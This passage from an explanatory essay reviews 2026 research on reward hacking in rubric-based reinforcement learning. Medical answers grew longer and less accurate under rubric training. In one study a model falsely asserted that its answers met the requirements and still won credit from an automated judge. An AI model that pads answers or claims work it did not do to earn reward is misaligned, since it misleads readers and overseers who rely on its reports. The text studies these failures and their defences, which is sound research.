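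In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of 12,956 items from real rubrics, mostly in medicine. 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. This imbalance is partly unavoidable, since it's much easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong.

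Graders don't always require an explicit statement. Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training credited a point and three stronger models all rejected it. In 34.6% of them, the grader had treated something missing or only implied as if the response had stated it. A stricter grader makes fewer such mistakes but gives the model more reason to spell everything out, so developers who improve the grader may get more restatement.

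### Higher scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak grader, many of the gains were spurious. Late in the medical training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 65% of the points the weak grader had newly credited, up from 39% early on. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

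The strong grader didn't solve the problem, however. When the three models compared medical responses using the rubric, they preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. Their average ratings without it, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
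| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and their conciseness ratings fell. The bottom of the conciseness scale stood for "extreme padding, repetition, or bloat", so redundancy probably increased, but the rating doesn't separate redundancy from tangents or extra facts.

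The instructions for judging without a rubric may have exaggerated the overall decline. They required the models to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate response. When the same three models judged responses to HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, though factual correctness and conciseness also fell.

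The responses contained more false claims mostly because they contained more claims. For a given question, responses that met more of the rubric tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. This is still a problem for readers with limited time, because they have more claims to check and can miss more errors.

Shortening answers may not improve them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), rubric training made answers four times as long. They covered more of the listed points but were less appropriate than the untrained model's answers, judged by physicians' criteria not used in training. Shortening the answers by 42% did not change their appropriateness. The paper attributes the problem to adding up separate points, since an answer can collect many of them and still be poor as a whole. If so, removing restatement would save readers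 time without fixing the answers' other faults.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reports a more blatant case. As rubric training went on, one model increasingly stated that its answers met the requirements, even when the derivation or explanation was missing. A search for such phrases flagged 3,082 of 4,096 answers, or about 75%. The automated judge had given the whole set an average score of 0.83. That score fell when another model regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to credit claims alone, removing credit where the supporting text was absent or was only a heading. This is the same sort of assurance as the restaurant recommendation's claim to have confirmed the budget, but it arose in training.

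*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a simple defense of leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward less reliably. That should discourage answers tailored to one exact list. But a restated condition that meets a rubric point still earns reward whenever that point stays in.

In these experiments, rubric training produced longer answers that covered more of the points listed in the rubric but were lower in overall quality. None of the experiments counted restatements, so it is unknown how much of the extra text repeats the question or the answer.

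### Can a wrong answer earn more by adding words?

| Signal | Can a wrong answer gain by adding words? | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes, if the words persuade more than they expose | Raters who check against the evidence |
| Prover-verifier training | A little | A known right answer |
| Rubric | Yes, by the weight of each point the words meet | Strict grading, and losing credit for errors |

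When a model is trained on approval, the outcome depends on how often raters check its answers, as in the earlier calculation. Copying the question into a wrong answer is safe because the copy rarely exposes the error.

The "little" in the second row follows from how the reward is calculated. Kirchner and colleagues compare each solution's verifier score with the average for that problem. In the helpful role, any solution that scores below the average gets −1. Above the average, a right solution's reward is the difference between its score and the average, and a wrong solution's reward is minus that difference. Adding enough words to move a wrong solution just past the average can therefore raise its reward from −1 to just under zero. The reward can never be positive, and past the average it falls as the solution becomes more persuasive.

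Their other version of the reward prevents this by giving every wrong solution the same low score, however convincing it is. But in this version the two roles diverged in style and the verifier learned less. In both versions, a right solution can still score higher by adding whatever raises the verifier's rating, including restatement.

Developers could apply the same idea to rubrics. In the ticket example, a penalty for a wrong total would make the padded £66 answer score below the bare £48 answer. But the padded £66 answer would still score above the bare £66 answer, so the model would still gain by padding its mistakes. To remove that gain, the grader would have to give no credit for any other point when the total is wrong. This requires knowing the right total, and developers use rubrics and raters mainly for questions where no known right answer is available.
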